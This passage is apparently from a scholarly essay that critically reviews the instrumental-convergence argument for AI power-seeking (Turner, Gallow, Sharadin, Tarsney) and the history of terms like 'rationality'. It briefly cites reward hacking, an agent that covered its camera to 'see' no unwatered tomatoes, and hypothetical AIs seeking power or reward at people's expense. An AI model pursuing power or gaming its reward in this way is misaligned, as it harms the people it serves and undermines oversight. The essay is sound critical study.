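Thorstad's remaining challenge is what he calls the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a rearrangement that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone. A robot with a reward of 0.9 for shutdown and less for everything else will shut down, even though four of the six arrangements of its rewards favour the room. The theorem's "tend" refers to most reward functions, not most machines, so the theorem predicts a machine's behaviour only if the machine could easily have ended up with one of the other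 arrangements.

Thorstad gives the example of choosing whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. There are two ways to assign these values to the two options, and robbery ranks highest in one of them. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, there would be 24 ways to assign the four values, and a crime would rank highest in 18. But the extra options hardly make him more likely to have become a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign the values at random.

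Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely in practice than others, and later add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. So the dispute is about training, and counting arrangements can't settle it. Thorstad expects even an imperfectly trained superintelligence to work out that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Someone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis will answer that a system could work this out without caring about it.

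### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. The claim that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power can mean either that power would be useful to the AI if it had it, or that it would be rational for the AI to pursue power. The first is easier to show, but predicting what an AI will do requires the second.

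A common answer is that acquiring power would have only small drawbacks for a superintelligent AI. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about what the AI wants. This reply seems too hasty, because some drawbacks, such as the risk of failure, do shrink as an agent becomes more capable. But an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would still lose time by developing new technology first.

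People who expect a catastrophe often argue that developers will deploy misaligned AIs, and that such AIs would pursue power without regard for humans. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be trivial, as in an AI that values green tea slightly too much. The argument works only if the AIs barely object to disempowering people, or want something else so much that it outweighs the objection. He grants that training goes wrong in smaller ways. For example, one system was rewarded when it could see no unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale.

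As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what an AI would do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the same model's choices implied values that it might deny if asked directly, and rejecting an imaginary plan is much easier than sticking to good values throughout a long task.

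Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines another word in the argument, "promotes". Philosophers generally agree that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of its goals. Bostrom seems to take promoting a goal to mean making success more likely, but he doesn't say compared with what. The comparison can't always be with doing nothing. If a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the hiring committee alone, doing nothing promotes their goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

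Sharadin's solution is to always state the alternative an action is being compared with. Almost whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people rather than poison, but that gives us no reason to fear him unless he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* promotes almost any goal, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. The frightening claim is that acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* promotes almost any goal, and Sharadin thinks this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers a rival view, on which an action promotes a goal by making the world fit the goal better, and concludes that this view doesn't support Bostrom's argument either.

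Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is a partial answer to Sharadin, because a fortune might make it slightly more certain of success. But acquiring a fortune takes time and might provoke people to interfere, so it could easily reduce the AI's overall chance of success. Whether it does depends on the goal and the situation, and an argument meant to apply to almost any goal can't assume a particular goal or situation.

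### What would a machine with random desires do?

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He calls an act convergent if Sia's chance of choosing it from *n* options is greater than 1 in *n*. With only two simple options, Sia is equally likely to choose either, so neither is convergent. When there are more options or the decision has several stages, he finds three biases in Sia's choices.

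- *Leaving less to chance.* Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain, another for certain, or a coin toss between two more. The coin toss averages two random values, so it is less likely to be either very good or very bad for her. If the values follow a bell curve, she picks the coin toss about 30 percent of the time and each certain outcome about 35 percent.
- *Preserving desires.* Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and can first change her desires so that she will definitely take the first. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers. If all the outcomes are equally promising in advance, she is better off keeping her desires two times in three.
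- *Keeping choices open.* If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait.

The last two biases work like the robot's choice between shutdown and the room, since the best of several random values usually beats a single one. Gallow agrees with much of Turner and colleagues' mathematics, but he doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or technology. For example, suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices later, so if Sia plans ahead and sticks to her plan, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

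These biases are also too small to make a catastrophe the default. Similarly, someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either. Gallow adds that eliminating humanity might not fit the biases. Trying to do so would leave more to chance, because people would respond unpredictably, and a world without other agents might offer Sia fewer choices.

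In an online discussion of Gallow's paper, a commenter objected to this definition of convergence. Gallow had proved that Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, but people who worry about AI want to know how her plan would begin. Suppose ten of 12 possible plans begin with improving her technology. Even if she is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, her favorite has a 10 in 12 chance of beginning that way. The commenter proposed applying the 1 in *n* test to first actions instead.

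That definition is better because a dangerous first move would matter whatever plan it belonged to. Gallow replied that two of his biases have opposite effects here. More plans begin by gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be larger. Other commenters doubted that the argument should start from random desires. Gallow assumes that how much Sia likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes any other, but an agent that likes one world will probably like others that resemble it. Real AIs also get their goals from training, which doesn't pick them at random.

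### When more power is always better

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis by separating three strengths of convergence. Given a choice between two positions, an agent that maximizes expected utility and has a random utility function might be *at least as likely* to choose the more powerful one, *more likely* to choose it, or *practically certain* to choose it. Tarsney assumes little about how the random utilities arise, except that no outcome gets special treatment, no set of goals is ruled out and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

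The result depends on what makes one position more powerful than another. Tarsney compares the lotteries over outcomes that an agent could bring about from each position.

| The more powerful position offers | At least as likely to choose it | More likely | Practically certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the other offers, and something more | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everything the other offers, with room to improve on it in every direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
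| The same as the first row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Yes | No | No |
| The same as the second row, but only after relabelling outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |

Survival roughly fits the first row, because a dead agent can't affect anything and a surviving one could get the same result by doing nothing. Money or computing power might fit the second row if they help with whatever the agent wants. In that case, the agent would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get them. These results are nearly true by definition, but they show that power is a convergent goal in a clear sense. They also don't depend on Turner and colleagues' model of rewards.

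Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so they don't fit any row. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one of them to 25 percent, leaving the rest equally likely.

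An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 0.92. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 rather than 0.11. So we can't say which position an agent is more likely to choose until we know whether agents are usually happy with most outcomes or only a few.

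*Absolute* power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an important exception. No position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis predicts most about AIs that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Even they may not seek it if they would have to give up a lot to get it, or if they already expect to do well without it. Thornley and MacAskill hope to create the second condition by paying risk-averse AIs. The thesis may predict very little in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-total control and trying to gain power is risky.

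So the fourth step of the argument for AI risk is sounder for an AI that could overpower everyone than for one that has to live among rivals. In both cases, the step still needs a premise about the AI's goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be anything like random, and says that training might reliably produce AIs that don't want power or would use it well. METR's August 2026 investigation of how AI agents behaved adds evidence that no theorem could provide about what particular trained systems did when they had the chance.

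## Why did the differences in meaning go unnoticed for so long?

People did notice the differences, so the question is why noticing them changed so little. A forum writer distinguished the economist's meaning of "utility" from the ethicist's in 2009, and in 2018 Shah showed that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Turner eventually and publicly accepted Ngo's objection to reasoning from optimal policies, but most other warnings about the argument's vocabulary had less effect. In 2024 Tan and colleagues listed ten critical works from the previous six years, and still found that most people working on AI alignment had "yet to absorb the thrust of these debates".

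### One word for businesses, superpowers and computers

In 1952 the mathematician Merrill Flood auctioned a babysitting job to his three teenage children. The job would go to whoever asked for the least money, and he let them team up to get a better deal. After a week they still hadn't reached an agreement, and the winning bid was 90 cents. Flood worked at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank with close ties to the US military. He concluded from game theory that the outcome was grossly irrational, and compared it to the mistakes of nations at war.

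*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (Erickson, Klein and colleagues, 2013) uses this story to introduce a change in the American social sciences after the Second World War. Earlier writers had often contrasted reason with following rules mechanically. Charles Babbage, who designed calculating machines in the nineteenth century, concluded from his work that even complex computation takes little or no intelligence. After the war, economists, mathematicians and military strategists began to define rationality as obedience to rules that a machine could follow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted "a complete set of rules of behavior in all conceivable situations". The economist Jacob Marschak took rational behaviour to mean following the rules of logic and arithmetic plus some further rules for making decisions. A "rational actor" could be a business, a chess player, the mafia, a parent, a computer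 or a nuclear superpower.

Writers on AI risk could apply the word "rational" to machines without stretching it, because others had already broadened it half a century earlier by ignoring almost everything about a chooser except the pattern of its choices. This made the theory of rational choice very general, but it left out how a chooser works inside, which is much of what people now want to know about AI.

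This history shows that the vocabulary was available and prestigious, but not that it caused any particular mistake. Van Dongen (2014), in *The historical contingency of rationality*, praises the book but thinks it leaves the rise of this idea of rationality largely unexplained, given that game theory rarely succeeded as a source of practical advice. Van Dongen suggests that military leaders may have liked the hawkish conclusions, but admits to having no real evidence for this. The idea also had critics at the time, including Herbert Simon, who studied how people decide with limited time and knowledge and clashed with economists over their insistence on optimizing.

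AI researchers were slow to adopt the economists' ideal. For decades, many of them judged programs by the standards of logic, and considered a program intelligent if its beliefs were consistent and its inferences sound. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook, instead defines a rational agent as one that "does the right thing". As a first approximation, the right thing is whatever will make the agent most successful, so someone has to decide how and when to measure success.

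A machine can be rational by this definition without wanting anything, like Russell and Subramanian's letter sorter. But many AI researchers also used the language of economics. Naudé quotes two who wrote in 2015 that their field aimed to build "a synthetic homo economicus", an artificial version of the perfectly rational person in economic theory.

People working on alignment gave the theory another job, which was to describe the humans whose wishes a machine should follow. Many of their methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they usually but not always pick the better option. In the most common version, the probability of choosing option *c* is

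P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliable the person is. If tea has a utility of 2 and coffee 1, a person with a β of 0 picks tea half the time. With a β of 1 they pick it 73 percent of the time, and with a β of 5 more than 99 percent.

Developers use models like this to turn people's comparisons between a chatbot's answers into a reward function, then train the chatbot to earn that reward. The same function therefore describes what people chose and sets the target for training. People discussing alignment often treat it as "human values" too, though nothing in the formula justifies this. If we multiply β and every utility by −1, the predicted choices stay the same, so the data fit equally well with someone who is trying to get what they like least. Tan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a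 preference for simple explanations isn't enough to rule out such readings.

### Forums instead of journals

Another explanation is that the arguments developed where few economists or philosophers would have checked them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes the people worried about AI risk as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. The community sustains itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with a university club, finds the forums, joins a company that builds language models, and keeps reading safety research on the forums after work. None of these steps requires the student to persuade a decision theorist that the arguments are sound.

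Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives some of the researchers' reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. (Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a major funder of AI safety.) David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, reported that researchers outside universities usually said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. The article also quotes researchers who worry that a tight-knit group will read too much into what it sees, and who compare recent studies of "scheming" by AI systems to failed research on ape language fifty years ago.

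This could explain why distinctions familiar to philosophers took so long to reach AI safety. It explains less convincingly why mistakes survived, because much of the best criticism appeared on the same forums. Shah and Thornley both published their objections there and argued with the people they were criticizing, and a more recent forum critique led to the change to "error-incoherence". *From paperclips to bombs*, a statistical analysis of how one such community writes about AI risk, found that most authors wrote about the full range of risks and hadn't split into ideological camps. That makes it less likely that the critics were simply writing for a different audience.

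Peer-reviewed papers have not reliably been better than the early essays. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 such papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate full of bold claims, often made without evidence. A fair test would compare those papers with unrefereed essays on the same questions, but the finding still makes it doubtful that peer review would have been enough to expose the differences in meaning in the early essays.

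### A program called GOAL

Researchers were giving programs flattering names before the forums existed. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about researchers who called parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. A researcher who uses such a name assumes what they are supposed to show, and is the person most likely to be misled by it. McDermott advised calling the program's main loop "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding.

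McDermott didn't object to descriptive names in ordinary programming. If a payroll program has a procedure called TAX, anyone can check whether it calculates the tax. But nobody in 1976 could say what a procedure had to do to count as understanding, so there was nothing to check the name against.

The proposal resembles the method of banning a disputed word that Chalmers described 35 years later. Suppose the warehouse robot's program stores the location of the packing bench under the name GOAL, and we rename it G0034. If we change the stored location, the robot drives somewhere else, so G0034 affects what it does. But if we move the bench and the robot still drives to the old spot, "address" is a better name for G0034 than "goal".

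The habit persisted, as Melanie Mitchell shows in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She quotes Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said that the goal of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, was to beat the best human players and not just mimic them. She adds that researchers name tests after the abilities they hope to measure, so a program can do well at "reading comprehension" without comprehending much. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner applies McDermott's complaint to writing about AI risk, and points out that Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI risk community, had already made a similar one in *Dreams of AI Design*.

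In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Steinhardt describe several ways AI researchers misuse words and give examples from their own papers.

- *Suggestive definitions.* A researcher gives a technique a name such as "curiosity" or "fear", and the ordinary meaning comes with it. Later authors will confuse some readers whether they keep the name or replace it.
- *Overloaded terms.* "Deconvolution" used to mean undoing a particular mathematical operation. After one influential paper, people began using it for a different operation, and another paper resorted to writing "upconvolution (deconvolution)".
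- *Suitcase words.* The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used this phrase for words like "consciousness" that pack many meanings together. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include an equation in *Superintelligence* that treats "intelligence" and "optimization power" as if each were a single number.

They also warn against "mathiness", the economist Paul Romer's name for mixing words and symbols so loosely that readers can slide from a formal claim to an informal one. When Lipton was a doctoral student, an experienced colleague said that one of his papers needed more equations because reviewers tend to find them convincing. Similarly, readers of a theorem about AI may not follow the proof, but may remember that somebody proved something about "power" or "rationality" and assume the word has its ordinary meaning.

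Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that the field grew too fast for its supply of experienced reviewers, that people excused weak arguments when the results were good, and that journalists and investors rewarded exciting language, though they call this speculation. Much of this happened at refereed conferences, which is further evidence against blaming the forums.

Naming habits are the best supported of these explanations, since anyone can look up the names. But most of the examples come from other areas of AI. They show that researchers often rely on a name instead of an argument, but not that this led anyone to fear power-seeking AI.

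### Philosophers and economists join in

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, brought a group of philosophers into the field on a fellowship. One of them was Gallow, whose draft *Instrumental Convergence?* went up on a forum for comments before the finished paper, *Instrumental Divergence*, appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. The same journal published Bales's paper on exploitation.

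In the draft, Gallow examines what "power" has to mean for the claim that it is useful for almost any goal to be true. If power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no downside, the claim is true by definition. But birthday candles are useful in the same sense if having them has no downside, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will try to acquire them. If power means having more options, the claim may be false, because more options take longer to consider and people with fewer may resent you. Turner and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by defining power with a formula, but most people who repeat the claim don't have that formula in mind.

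Philosophers have also begun to examine the term "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the simple view that research counts as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find this view appealing but in tension with how people in the field talk about their own work.

Economists came to the subject later. Naudé wrote in 2023 that they had contributed little to work on alignment. That year, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 shopping budgets to test whether its choices were consistent, and economists have since tested many more models for consistency.

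Contact with the other field doesn't necessarily clear up the differences in meaning. Naudé is an economist, but treats loss functions, which measure a program's errors, as equivalent to utility functions with the sign reversed. This is fine as mathematics, because minimizing errors is the same as maximizing their negative. But a program that has learned to tell cats from dogs this way doesn't necessarily prefer anything to anything else. Training in economics evidently doesn't guarantee that the axioms are stated correctly either. Naudé gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem with only three of its four axioms, leaving out independence, just as Omohundro, a computer scientist, had left out completeness.

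The new tests can also cause confusion. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that language models can look irrational because people judge them by a different standard from the one they were trained to meet. A model trained to predict text may be predicting very well when it reproduces a common human mistake, yet fail an economist's test because of the same answer.

### Would clearer words have helped?

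The main problem may have been overly idealized models or a missing premise, rather than ambiguous terms. Thornley mainly objects that nobody has shown that advanced AI will have complete preferences. Turner's retraction was about treating trained systems as if they were optimal. Either mistake is possible even when every term is precisely defined.

Gallow's draft is good evidence for this view. He criticizes inferring that power is worth pursuing from the fact that it is useful to have, but adds that his results don't depend on this criticism. He tests directly whether power is worth pursuing and still finds only weak support for predicting a catastrophe.

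Naudé also blames the theory more than the words. Expected utility theory works best in what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds", such as chess, where the rules settle in advance everything that could happen. Outside such worlds, a decision-maker may not be able to list the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. Naudé concludes that AI systems built on this theory will be limited to narrow uses, which would make worries about alignment less urgent. That conclusion is less reassuring now that companies sell assistants that browse the internet and spend their users' money. If the theory fits only small worlds, it is a poor guide to what those assistants will do. Tan and colleagues suggest studying how such systems work and what economic or evolutionary pressures act on them.

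A missing premise and a misleading word can also be parts of the same problem. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had described how an imaginary AI called Alex might come to seek reward at people's expense. In a discussion under *Dreams of AI alignment*, one participant thought that her argument depended heavily on the word "reward", and that without it there was less reason to expect Alex to seek reward rather than something else. Another disagreed, pointing out that Cotra openly discusses what "maximize reward" might mean.

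Readers could test whether the argument depends on the word "reward" by replacing it with McDermott's meaningless label "G0034". Training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a high G0034, so the argument needs a reason why Alex, the AI being trained, would end up wanting G0034. One such reason would be that Alex has learned to predict G0034 and does better in training by pursuing it. If the argument includes a reason like this, the word "reward" was harmless. If it doesn't, a premise was missing from the start. A better word wouldn't have supplied that premise, but readers would probably have asked for it sooner.

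### In defence of loose borrowing

Scientists often work together well without agreeing on what their words mean. The historian of science Peter Galison compares them to traders from different cultures, who can agree that a certain amount of fish is worth a certain amount of cloth even if they attach quite different meanings to both. Such traders develop a simplified common language, and Galison calls the places where this happens "trading zones". In one of his examples, physicists, mathematicians, statisticians and engineers worked together from the 1940s on to develop ways of simulating nuclear reactions with random numbers, though they disagreed about what a simulation was.

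Economics and AI have trades like this too. Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, often can't take into account that someone who has just bought a printer will want ink but not a second printer. Naudé describes a 2021 study in which Jenkins and colleagues improved such a system's predictions of people's choices by building in utility functions from economics. The researchers didn't have to settle whether the system, or its users, really had those utility functions.

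Lipton and Steinhardt accept part of this defence. They think a suitcase word such as "artificial intelligence" makes a good name for a university department, and that very high standards can keep original ideas out of print. McDermott likewise thought AI could progress only by pursuing weird ideas. A demand for strict definitions might have discouraged Omohundro from giving the 2008 talk, and others could not then have corrected it.

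But writers can borrow loosely and still be open about it. Lipton and Steinhardt admire a paper on dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The paper includes lengthy speculation about a resemblance to sexual reproduction, but keeps it in a section labelled "Motivation", and readers can use the technique without believing it.

Galison's traders also find out fairly soon whether an exchange worked. If the simulated reaction doesn't match the real one, or the recommendations get worse, somebody has to ask what the other side meant. For years after 2008, writers on AI risk mostly exchanged predictions about machines that didn't exist yet. An economist and a programmer could agree that advanced AI would be "rational", with no machine whose behavior would have shown them that they meant different things by the word.
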